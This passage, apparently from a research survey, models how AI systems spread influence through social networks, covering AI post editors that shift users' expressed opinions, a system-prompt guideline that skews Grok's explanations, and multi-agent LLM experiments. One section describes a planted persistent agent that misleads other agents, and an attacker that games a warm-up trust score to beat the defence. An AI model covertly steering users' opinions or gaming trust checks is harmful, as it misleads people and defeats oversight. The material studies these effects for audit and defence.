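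M1 is the key intermediary by either method. M2 carries 46 per cent of the influence on T, yet if M2 leaves, the influence on T rises from 0.47 to 0.71, because M2 passed on the chatbot's view but was also T's main source of news. As with removing the AI system itself, the result depends on where people redirect their attention. The amounts passing through M1 and M2 add up to more than h_T because many walks visit both.

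This choice does not arise in much of the literature on key players, because the weights in the networks it studies need not sum to one. In *Who's Who in Networks*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) analyse a game in which each player chooses how much effort to make and gains more from it when their contacts make more. The key player is the one whose removal lowers total effort the most. They show that this player has the highest b²/m, where b counts the walks that start from a player and m counts those that also return to that player, with longer walks counting for less in both. The key player is not necessarily the most active one, because removing a player also changes how much effort the others make.

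Sun and colleagues adapt the idea to a single sender and a single recipient, which is closer to the case of A and T. They define the key intermediary as the person whose silence most reduces the expected number of times the recipient hears the message. In a 15-node example, one node ranks first when everybody passes messages on, but it ties with another when the sender and the recipient do not. The leading candidates differ by less than one per cent under either rule, so the ranking at the top would mean little if the weights were estimated from real data.

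Intermediaries can also matter jointly when none matters alone. Suppose T listens equally to two people who both get everything they know from M1. If one leaves, T listens only to the other and her h stays the same, but if both leave, M1 can no longer influence T through them. Sun and colleagues make the related point that repeatedly picking the best single node can miss the best group, because it ignores the links inside the group.

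Harmonic influence centrality, which Vassio and colleagues introduced, measures how much each person's opinion influences everyone else's. A person's score is the sum of everyone else's opinions once they settle, with that person's opinion fixed at 1 and the existing fixed sources held at 0. In the office, with both A and N held at 0, the scores are 1.33 for M1, 0.95 for M2 and 0.30 for T. Multiplying a person's score by their h gives the AI system's influence on everyone else through that person. For M1 this is 1.33 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is all of the AI system's influence on the two non-users.

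For a network without loops in which all ties are equally strong, Vassio and colleagues prove that with a single opposing source at the edge, the most influential person is the one next to it, who cuts everyone else off from the opposition. With two or more opposing sources at the edges, the most influential person lies on a path between two of them, at a branching point if there is one. Calculating influence exactly requires solving a separate set of equations for each person. Vassio and colleagues offer a shortcut in which neighbours exchange messages, which is exact in networks without loops. *Effects of Network Communities and Topology Changes in Message-Passing Computation* (2018) reports that the shortcut generally overestimates the true value in other networks.

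*Strategic influence in social networks* (Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) models two sources with fixed, opposite opinions that each choose one member of a DeGroot network as an intermediary. When one source has more impact than the other, it generally chooses a central person, while the weaker source generally chooses someone who is easy to influence. AI developers do not usually choose their users this way, but a campaign that used a chatbot might.

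### Common sources and like-minded friends

T's opinion can match the AI system's stance without any routed influence, for example because both draw on a common source. Suppose a think tank publishes a report in favour of the four-day week, the developer trains the system on it, and T reads it herself. She gives the report 7/15 of her weight and the news source the rest, so she settles at 0.467, as in the office example. But a walk from T now ends at the report or the news source without reaching the AI system, so h_T is zero.

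Similarity between friends can have the same effect. T may favour a four-day week because she has small children, and eat lunch with M1 because M1 has small children too. If M1 uses a chatbot whose answers favour the four-day week, then T, M1 and the chatbot all agree, even if M1 has never influenced T's opinion. Across a large population, this pattern alone would make users' friends agree with the system more than other people do.

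When only the system's stance changes, T's final opinion moves if the system's influence reaches her through intermediaries, but not if she only shares a source with the system or resembles its user. Timing is weaker evidence of influence. If T's opinion rises one step after M1's, M1 may have persuaded her, or M1 may have read the think tank's report first.

These explanations can also be true together. T may have chosen M1 because they were similar and still give M1 half her weight, and h_T is then the same as if they had met by chance. But fixed weights cannot represent friendships that form because opinions changed. If the chatbot persuades M1 of T's view and the two start having lunch together as a result, the system has changed whom T listens to, and h does not include that effect.

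## AI systems that edit or select what people see of one another

An AI system can also influence T by changing the messages that pass between her and her colleagues. Some platforms offer to polish a post before its author publishes it, or to explain a post to the people who read it. Others predict what each user thinks and use those predictions to choose what to show them.

### An editor between speaker and listener

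Tsirtsis and colleagues represent an editing system by a function f, which turns the opinion x that a person holds into the opinion f(x) that others read in the edited post. In its linear form,

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν,

where m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. The neutral point ν is the one opinion that the edit leaves unchanged. With m = 0.9 and ν = 1, for example, a post at 0.4 comes out at 0.46. People update as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that they hear edited opinions:

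x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij f(x_j(t)).

Substituting for f splits the last term into two parts, with weight (1 − λ_i) m on other people's actual opinions and weight (1 − λ_i)(1 − m) on ν. The second is the weight of the "invisible neighbor", whose persistent opinion is therefore ν.

The random walk needs only a small change. If the token does not stop at a person's innate opinion, the AI system stops it on its next move with probability 1 − m. If everyone has the same λ, the chance of ending at the AI system is the same from every starting point, so

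h = (1 − λ)[(1 − m) + m h], which gives h = (1 − λ)(1 − m) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, this is 0.08/0.28, or 0.286. An editor that moves each message a tenth of the way to its neutral point therefore supplies 29 per cent of everyone's final opinion, whatever the network's structure.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift in average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the change that results from editing everyone's innate opinion once. If the average innate opinion is x̄, the one-off bias is (1 − m)(ν − x̄). When everyone is equally stubborn and the weights each person receives sum to 1, the final shift is h(ν − x̄). Dividing one by the other gives the amplification factor,

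(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)),

which is 2.86 in the example. If ν is 0.9 and the average innate opinion is 0.4, a single round of editing raises the average to 0.45, while repeated conversation through the editor raises it to 0.54 and turns a group that leaned against the proposal into one that leans in favour.

The factor is also the average number of edited messages that a walk includes before it stops. The editor alters an opinion each time it passes from one person to another, so a small bias accumulates until people's innate opinions limit it.

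| λ | m | AI system's final weight h | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 2.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Heavier editing increases the editor's total influence but lowers the amplification factor, because it stops the walk sooner. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so conversation dilutes the editor's bias when people keep half or more of their weight on their innate opinions.

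The direction of the shift depends on the audience as well as the editor. An editor with a neutral point of 0.6 raises opinions in a community that would otherwise settle at 0.3 and lowers them in a separate community that would otherwise settle at 0.8. An editor that favours a policy on average can therefore weaken the views of the policy's keenest supporters.

When only some people use the editor, its users may be the people it influences least. Suppose M1 stops asking the chatbot about the four-day week and gives that attention to the news source, but uses the chatbot to polish messages to colleagues, with m = 0.9 and ν = 1. Nobody else uses it, and all three people have λ = 0. Without the editing, everyone would settle at the news source's opinion of 0. With it, M1 settles at 0.02, M2 at 0.07 and T at 0.09. The editing affects M1's opinion only through M2, whereas T reads M1's edited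 messages directly.

T gives M1's expressed opinion a weight of 0.5, and the editor supplies a tenth of that opinion, so T places a direct weight of 0.05 on a system she has never used. The remaining 0.04 of the editor's influence on her passes through intermediaries. A direct audit could find the bias in the text by comparing M1's drafts with the edited versions, but it would find almost no change in M1's own opinion.

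This result depends on the assumption that authors are unaffected by the edited versions of their own posts. The assumption is doubtful because Tsirtsis and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated model biased the opinions that users expressed. If M1 were affected in the same way, the influence on all three people would be larger.

### How language models change the posts they edit

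Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether real language models have such biases by giving nine of them human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Eight of the models have open weights, and the ninth is the proprietary gpt-5.6-luna. The models turned one-sentence arguments from the internet into posts, or improved existing Twitter posts, under instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

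A set of five classifiers for each topic scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), according to how closely it resembled human-written examples of each side. An edit's bias is the text's score after the edit minus its score before. When Gemma 3 12B improved the Twitter posts, it moved them significantly in favour on five of the six topics and against on the sixth, atheism. The other models' biases were broadly similar, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no statistically significant bias.

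The main analysis left out edits that moved a post across the midpoint, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Such reversals were common for some models. The table gives the percentage of texts on each side that were on the other side after editing.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour to against |
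|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61 | 0.4 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57 | 6 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 17 | 2 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 22 | 2 | 11 |
| Atheism | 1 | 19 | 4 | 2 |

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B received a post arguing that God is impossible because miracles are impossible. Its improved version suggested that calling miracles impossible limits God's power, and the score fell from 0.84 to 0.17. The main estimates leave out such cases, so they are too low if users accept edits without reading them closely.

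The scores are a weak point. The classifiers agreed with human labels on about 87 per cent of the Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the arguments, but on only 82 per cent of the posts about feminism. Random errors would produce reversals in both directions, so they cannot explain why the reversals mostly go one way, but a systematic error could. Language models tend to make posts more upbeat, and upbeat posts may resemble the human examples in favour of feminism, against the death penalty and against atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues propose a study in which human readers would judge whether the edited posts express a different opinion or only a different mood.

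### Stated opinions and editing bias

Asking a model for its opinion on a topic gives only limited information about which way its edits lean. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored the models' own statements on each topic with the same classifiers. Across five of the models, one from each family, and the six Twitter topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in editing bias.

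When asked about atheism, the models gave favourable opinions, but their edits tended to shift other people's posts against it. An audit that relied on asking the models for their opinions would have got the direction of their influence wrong. An editor's neutral point has to be estimated by comparing drafts with edited versions.

### From edited posts to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated conversation on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They estimated f from Gemma 3 12B's edits, so f was no longer linear, and applied it to every post by a randomly chosen share of users. In the main simulation, stubbornness averaged 0.3 and about 40 per cent of users initially leaned in favour of abortion. Without the editor, the average opinion stayed against abortion. As more users adopted the editor, the average moved further in favour.

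The simulations also varied how stubborn users were and how many leaned in favour. With 60 per cent of users editing their posts, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the linear model this factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when λ is 0.3 and reaches 8.9 only when λ is about 0.1. The simulations do not meet all the conditions of that formula, so the limit doesn't strictly apply, but the 8.9 probably comes from a population that holds its first opinions very loosely. The shift itself was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the editor favoured the smaller side.

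In one variant, where people with stronger opinions were less likely to use the editor, the average shifted further in the direction of the editor's bias even though fewer posts passed through it. This is possibly because the editor had been toning down the strongest posts on the side it favored, as the linear model predicts for opinions beyond the neutral point.

The 60 per cent adoption rate and the rule that adopters accept every edit are both assumptions. LinkedIn withdrew the most prominent tool of this kind, its post improver, in 2026 after more than two years. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the replacement proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. If it works as intended, its m is close to 1 and its influence close to zero. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 posts on X involving the platform's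 AI assistant, Grok. People there clearly bring an AI system into their conversations, but a count of posts does not give the share of users who rely on it.

These simulations also use simulated opinions, but there is evidence from real people in small groups. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three used text chat to divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Language models that facilitated the discussion shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points but did not significantly improve agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome, so asking them whether the process was fair would not have exposed the steering.

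Unlike an editor, a facilitator addresses the group openly, and a group of three has no distant members to influence. The experiment supports the claim that an AI system within a conversation can change what a group decides, but it does not test whether a larger network amplifies the change.

### One instruction in "Explain this post"

A platform can change the direction of a model's influence without retraining the model. X's "Explain this post" feature asks Grok to add context to a post for the reader. In the opinion model above, the post's opinion is x and the opinion the context supports is f(x). Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They generated five explanations per post, each containing three claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. A second language model, GPT-5.4,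 classified each claim as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones by 24 percentage points (95 per cent credible interval 9 to 38). It also opposed pro-choice posts more often, by 4 points.

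X's instructions to Grok contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out one at a time and repeated the test. A guideline requesting scientific studies and data made claims less neutral, but only the guideline to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" significantly increased the lean towards the pro-life side. Including it added 20 points to the gap in support and 5 to the gap in opposition, and without it neither gap was statistically significant.

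The sample is small, covers one topic and consists of posts from 2016. The comparison between guidelines is more convincing than the overall percentages because it uses the same posts and the same judge for each guideline, so many classification errors should cancel out. The test did not measure whether readers changed their minds. It does show how people can miss a lean when they look at one answer at a time, since each explanation may be accurate and the lean appears only when someone compares explanations of opposing posts. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), EU rules do not directly address this kind of influence.

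### Platforms that predict what people think

An editor pulls opinions towards its neutral point, but a platform can change where opinions settle without favouring any side. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, model a platform that predicts each person's opinion, shows them matching content, and retrains on the opinions people express afterwards. At the start of each round, person i's opinion is

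(1 − β_i) x_i(0) + β_i p_i,

where p_i is the platform's prediction and β_i is the person's susceptibility to the platform. People then talk to one another as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with this mixture in place of their innate opinion. Afterwards the platform observes what they think and updates its predictions. Under what Wu and colleagues call perfect prediction, the next prediction for each person is exactly the opinion that person last expressed.

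Even this accurate platform brings people's opinions closer together. Without the platform, two people who listen only to each other, with innate opinions of 0 and 1 and a stubbornness of 0.5, settle at 1/3 and 2/3. With it, they finish at 0.48 and 0.52 if both have β = 0.9 and they talk until their opinions settle in each round. Wu and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibilities, the platform leaves the average opinion unchanged and reduces the variance more as β rises. As β approaches 1, opinions approach consensus in any connected network, provided everyone gives some weight both to their peers and to their own starting opinion.

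The convergence occurs because the platform repeats people's recent opinions back to them, and those opinions already contain some of what their friends think. If opinions settle in each round, the final outcome is the same as in an ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model in which each person's stubbornness is

λ(1 − β) / (1 − λβ).

In the two-person example, this lowers the stubbornness from 0.5 to 0.09. Someone who saw only the final opinions could not tell whether a platform had weakened people's attachment to their first views or those people had always been open to persuasion.

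Because all these models take weighted averages, opinions never leave the range set by the innate opinions and the sources. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) drops this restriction in a linear model of errors. Resharing and ranking multiply the errors that people pass on by a factor α, and verification or forgetting removes a share δ. An AI system supplies a share μ of everyone's information and retrains on what people believe. The paper's equations imply that errors die out if (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.3, errors die out when α is 1.1 and grow when it is 1.2. The equations are approximations for small errors, so they show whether errors start to grow but not how large they become. Hitting probabilities cannot describe the growing case because the errors do not settle to fixed values.

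### Influence on people who ignore their peers or the platform

A platform's predictions can connect people who have no contact with one another. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who views five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day will probably see a recommendation for that laptop.

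Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a platform that observes only some people and uses their average opinion as its prediction for everyone else. Suppose the platform does not observe T, who has stopped listening to her colleagues but still reads her feed. With an innate opinion of 0 and β = 0.5, she settles at half the average opinion of the people the platform observes. If one of them had a different innate opinion, that average and T's final opinion would both change. The theorem assumes that the observed people form a connected group and that each of them gives some weight to their peers and some to their own innate opinion. The platform carries strangers' influence to T by a route that would not appear on a map of her friendships.

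The opposite case, in which someone ignores the platform but listens to people who use it, is closer to T's original situation. Wu and colleagues study it in a complete network, where everyone listens equally to everyone else. All innate opinions are 0, everyone is equally stubborn, and opinions settle in each round. The platform always shows one person content at a fixed opinion s and predicts everyone else's opinion perfectly. A person with zero susceptibility to the platform still moves towards s. They prove that this person moves further when the others are more susceptible to the platform, even though the others receive only accurate predictions.

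For example, let M1, M2 and T form a complete network with a stubbornness of 0.5. The platform always shows content at s = 1 to M1, which is fully susceptible to it. T ignores the platform.

| | M1 | M2 | T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 ignores the platform | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| M2 is fully susceptible | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The platform shows M2 only M2's own latest opinion. But M1 has already shifted that opinion, and each repetition replaces more of M2's innate opinion of 0, which had been keeping the group's opinions closer to 0. An audit of M2's feed would find only accurate predictions, although those predictions raise the platform's influence on T by half. T rises gradually, from 0.2 after the first round to 0.24 after the second and 0.264 after the third, so a test of a single version of the platform would miss a third of its eventual effect.

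The direction of the result does not depend on the network being complete, which few real networks are. Perfect prediction has the same effect on final opinions as lower stubbornness, and Boudourides's result that lowering anyone's stubbornness never reduces a fixed source's influence also applies to incomplete networks. The assumption of perfect prediction is harder to defend, because a real platform has to infer opinions from clicks and posts, and it makes mistakes.

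Wu and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations on 2,163 connected users of the social network Pokec. They took each user's opinion of smoking from profile text and compared perfect prediction with three ways of estimating the opinions of users the platform could not observe. The variance of opinions fell over successive rounds with all four methods. When the platform steered a random tenth of users towards 1, a user who ignored it drifted further from their original opinion with each retraining. But when a neural network made the predictions, opinions sometimes diverged without a clear trend.

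Wu and colleagues simulated changes in opinion using real profile texts and friendships. They set users' susceptibility to the platform at about 0.9 on average, so its predictions largely replaced users' innate opinions at the start of every round. They gave users a similar average stubbornness towards their friends. They assumed both values rather than estimating them from Pokec users' behaviour, and the size of the effect on someone who ignores the platform depends on both.

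## Do people and language models average opinions linearly?

The AI system's share of T's final opinion is 7/15 only if the weights never change. M1 must give the AI system half of their attention however far its stance is from M1's own view. Gabbay (2019) describes a linear model as one in which the distance a person moves is proportional to the difference between their opinion and the one they hear. Nobody can therefore end up outside the range of the opinions they average. Experiments can test both properties in people and in groups of language models.

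### Experiments with people

In *Assessing the Model*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2011) tested their model on groups of two, three and four people. Participants reported their opinions before and after a discussion, and how much weight they had given themselves and each other member in forming their final opinion. The model could then predict final opinions from the initial opinions and the weights. One weakness is that the weights are self-reported. Someone who ended up agreeing with a colleague may conclude that they listened to that colleague, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Friedkin later reported further support from groups that appraised images of nine animals and of two nations, Russia and North Korea. People's opinions rarely settled outside the limits the model sets.

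In small-group experiments, people's susceptibility to others, 1 − λ, has been roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which puts their stubbornness, λ, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If everyone in the office had λ = 0.5, M1's hitting probability would fall from 0.60 to 0.26 and T's from 0.47 to 0.08. At λ = 0.7, T's would be 0.03. So even if the linear model describes people well, routed influence may be small. But people have less time to persuade one another in a single laboratory discussion than over months of shared lunches.

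The weights also change over time. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo track how members' influence on one another changes as small groups discuss a series of issues. Weights estimated from a discussion of the four-day week might therefore not apply to the next topic.

Group polarization is harder to reconcile with averaging. After a discussion, like-minded people often hold views more extreme than the group's average view beforehand. Modellers usually reproduce this by giving members with extreme opinions more weight, which Gabbay calls "extremist-tilting". Even then, nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme member was at the start.

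Economists have instead asked whether people average at all or reason like statisticians. A Bayesian learner works out what each piece of news implies given where it came from, and so counts repeated information only once. A DeGroot learner takes what others say at face value. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) compared the two in experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a university in Mexico City. Each participant joined a network of seven, received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true, and made a guess. In every later round, participants saw their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again.

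Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students were Bayesian, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The table shows how often participants acted in ways they would not have in an all-Bayesian group.

| Behaviour | Indian villagers (%) | Mexican students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong guess that their close circle agreed on | 94.6 | 30.3 |
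| Failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw | 82.9 | 54.5 |
| Reacted to neighbours after learning which clue was in the majority | 94.5 | 60.0 |
| Reacted to a neighbour who saw nothing they did not see | 93.1 | 61.4 |

These results suggest that many people take others' views at face value, but they are not evidence for linear averaging, because participants could only guess one way or the other. A "DeGroot" participant in this study follows the majority of the guesses they see. An experiment by Corazzini and co-authors, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues summarise, is closer to the model. People in networks of four tried to estimate the average of their private clues and could pass on exact numbers. They counted some clues more than once in their final estimates, as DeGroot's rule predicts. In another experiment, with networks of three, people's behaviour was consistent with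 Bayesian learning.

Double counting matters for routed influence because T hears the chatbot's view from M1 and again from M2, who got it from M1. If T were a Bayesian who knew where her colleagues' views came from, she would not treat M2's agreement as separate evidence.

### Cut-offs, thresholds and repetition

Bounded confidence models replace the proportional shift with a hard cut-off, so people ignore any opinion too far from their own. Suppose everyone in the office starts at 0, ignores opinions more than 0.5 away, and spreads the freed weight over the opinions they still listen to. With the AI system at 1, M1 ignores it and T stays at 0. With the system at 0.4, no two opinions ever differ by more than 0.4, so the linear model holds exactly and T settles at 7/15 × 0.4, or 0.19. A developer relying on the linear model would therefore expect softening the system's stance from 1 to 0.4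 to lower T's opinion from 0.47 to 0.19, but under bounded confidence T's opinion would rise from 0 to 0.19.

Thresholds matter when people have to choose a side. Suppose each person in the office either supports the four-day week (1) or opposes it (0). A person supports it whenever supporters hold at least a certain share of the weight that person assigns. The weights are the same as before, and everyone starts out opposed.

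| Rule | M1 | M2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Threshold of 0.50 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.51 for T, 0.50 for the others | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the AI system's half of M1's weight is just enough to persuade M1. M1 has half of T's weight, so T adopts the view too, and M1 and T together have 0.6 of M2's weight, which persuades M2. The whole office ends up with the AI system's view, so the view spreads further than it does in the linear model. If T's threshold is 0.51 instead, M1 alone can't persuade her. Without T, only 0.4 of M2's weight favours the view, so the influence stops at the user.

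Majority-following in the villages and the university has the same effect. Chandrasekhar and colleagues define a clan as a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Once a clan of majority-followers agrees, its members never change their minds, because outsiders can't outvote the clan. The AI system would therefore have no influence on a clan that opposed the four-day week. But a clan that the system had already persuaded would keep its view after the developer corrected the system, whereas in the linear model people's opinions eventually follow the system's new stance.

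In the linear model, repetition can't move T past M1's own opinion, even if M1 praises the four-day week every day for years. If T instead switches permanently once she has heard an argument ten times, M1's weight in her average affects only how long the switch takes. An observer who stopped watching after she had heard it nine times would find no influence.

### A persistent agent at the hub or at the edge

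Groups of language models are easier to test than groups of people, because experimenters can decide who hears whom and read every agent's stated opinion in every round. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested groups of four to eight agents on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, 100 about common sense and 100 about which software tool suits a request. They first answered alone and then exchanged messages for ten rounds, stating a probability for each answer every time. The experimenters instructed one agent in each group to treat a wrong answer as its own belief and keep defending it.

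The Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted these conversations well. It accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in stated probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it only to the conversation up to round 7, it still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. But the conversations usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might have done nearly as well on this second test. Predictions improved when the weights could change after each round, which suggests that the weights were not quite fixed.

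The most relevant comparison is between different positions of the persistent agent in the network. In a star network, one agent is the hub and the others, the leaves, communicate only with the hub. A persistent agent at a leaf can reach the other leaves only through the hub, just as the chatbot reaches T only through her colleagues. Abedini and colleagues took questions the group got right without the persistent agent and measured how often other agents that started with the right answer finished with a wrong one. The table compares their averages for groups of six with the linear model's hitting probabilities, calculated for agents with λ = 0.2 that weigh all their neighbours equally.

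| Position of the persistent agent | Average h of the other five | Share of answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Any position, everyone connected | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The two columns measure different things, because λ = 0.2 is only an illustration and an answer flips only when an opinion crosses over. But their order is the same and their proportions are similar. The result for the leaf is also evidence of routed influence. The hub is one of the five other agents, so if the persistent agent had changed only the hub's answers, the share could not have exceeded 0.20. Some leaves that never heard the persistent agent must have changed their answers too, although a few may have done so by chance.

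The weights depended on more than the links between agents. In one defence, the system's owner scored each agent on ten warm-up questions, attached the scores to its messages, and told the agents reading them to rely on the scores. With Qwen3 235B, this cut the attacker's success from 0.22 to 0.03. When the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly, its success rose to 0.61. The network was the same in each case, and only the message labels and the attacker's warm-up answers changed.

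### Updates that no average can produce

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tests eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Dhayalkar gave each model a chat history in which it had already stated how likely a claim was, followed by a message with another agent's figure. He then calculated the model's revised figure from the probabilities it assigned to each digit. The 45 claims included truths, popular myths (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and unsettled questions. Testing every combination of seven starting figures, seven peer figures and four wordings, plus controls without a peer, gave 73,080 measurements.

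Depending on the model, between 22 and 68 per cent of revised figures fell outside the range between the model's own figure and its peer's. Part of this is drift, because the models also changed their figures when they heard from no peer. When only updates against this drift are counted, the share was between 4 and 38 per cent. When model and peer were at least 0.30 apart, 5 to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer. Moving away amounts to giving the peer a negative weight, which a hitting probability cannot represent, though drift may also explain some of these updates.

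Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds, using the models' measured responses instead of running the models, and fixed the opinions of up to 10 per cent of the agents at 0.95. These stubborn agents moved the final average by at most 0.15. Simple averaging predicts a much larger shift. If each agent moved halfway towards one randomly chosen contact per round, fixing a tenth of the population at 0.95 would raise the average from 0.5 to about 0.86 in 30 rounds.

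The stubborn agents mainly prevented agreement. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of simulated populations that reached consensus fell from 90.7 to 16.7 per cent. The measure may exaggerate the fall, because a population counted as agreeing only if the standard deviation of its opinions was below 0.12. If the standard deviation included the stubborn agents, a tenth of the population at 0.95 would rule out consensus even if everyone else agreed on a value below 0.55.

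The claim in the title rests on the finding that algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a network is as a whole, explained none of the variation in final averages. In the linear model, however, connectivity mainly determines how fast a group converges, while the opinion it converges to depends on who holds which opinion and how much weight others give them. Algebraic connectivity doesn't identify who is at the hub, so this result doesn't contradict the difference Abedini and colleagues found between hub and leaf.

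### A bias that acts as another source

Much of the disagreement may come from the models' own leanings. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 30 agents that posted about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They assigned each agent a starting opinion, scored its posts with a language-processing tool, and tested which additions to DeGroot's model improved predictions for new runs. Adding stubbornness or giving more weight to like-minded neighbours barely helped. Adding a pull on all agents towards a single opinion, which depended on the language model and topic, cut the error in the predicted average by up to 88 per cent.

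In the linear model, such a bias is one more fixed source that everybody hears directly, so influence from elsewhere fades faster. The table shows how much influence survives each link of a one-way chain, calculated from the values that Probine and colleagues fitted.

| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
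| Qwen3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Even at the highest value, less than a quarter of the influence is left after two links. The bias can also explain why a stubborn minority has so little effect. If a tenth of the population held one fixed opinion, it would supply about 9 per cent of everyone else's final opinion with Gemma 3's values for gun control, but only 0.1 per cent with Llama 3.1's. The small effect in Dhayalkar's simulations is therefore compatible with averaging, provided the average includes the model's own bias. Even with that bias included, averaging can't explain the updates that moved away from a peer and against the model's drift.

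The experiments also differ in how they set starting opinions. Abedini and colleagues let each agent answer alone first, so its innate opinion already contained the language model's leaning, and stubbornness in their fits can account for the effect of a bias. Probine and colleagues assigned opinions that often conflicted with the language model's leaning, which separates the effect of stubbornness from that of bias. They also repeatedly reminded the agents of their assigned opinions, and they caution that the bias may partly reflect the prompts or the way they scored the posts.

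The persistent agents also persuaded in different ways. Abedini and colleagues' attacker gave reasons and rebutted objections, whereas the peer's message in Dhayalkar's measurements followed one of four short templates. Wording alone made a large difference in Dhayalkar's simulated populations of Qwen2.5-3B, where the final average was 0.30 when agents stated their figures assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

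Model size may also matter. The smallest of Abedini and colleagues' six models, with 14 billion parameters, fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model worst and gave in to the attacker most often. All the models in these experiments are much less capable than the best ones now in use, so it is uncertain whether newer models average more consistently.

Other simulations suggest that the position of persistent agents still matters in larger networks. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, mostly used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate users in networks based on Twitter and Reddit. They fixed the opinions of up to six agents at one extreme or the other. These agents increased polarization much more than agents who started at the extremes but whose opinions could still change. The effect was largest when the fixed agents were spread across different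 communities. Fixed sources on opposite sides also keep opinions apart in the linear model. But the researchers instructed agents to be stubborn to different degrees, so the results don't show how language models behave without such instructions.

### What an agent sees and what it uses

A map of who hears whom may not give the right weights even when averaging is linear. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish the messages an agent is exposed to from the ones that influence it. In their model, agent i gives source j a score s_ij, which is high if i often sees j's messages and j is prominent in the network. The weight that j actually receives is

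C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β),

where β is the width of the agent's attention. Suppose three sources score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, these scores are also the weights. With β = 0.3, the top source gets 0.81, and with β = 3 it gets only 0.39.

In the office, T hears M1 and M2 equally often. Her hitting probability would be 0.61 if she paid attention only to M1, and 0.29 if she paid attention only to M2. Someone who recorded every lunch conversation, but not what T paid attention to, could not tell these cases apart.

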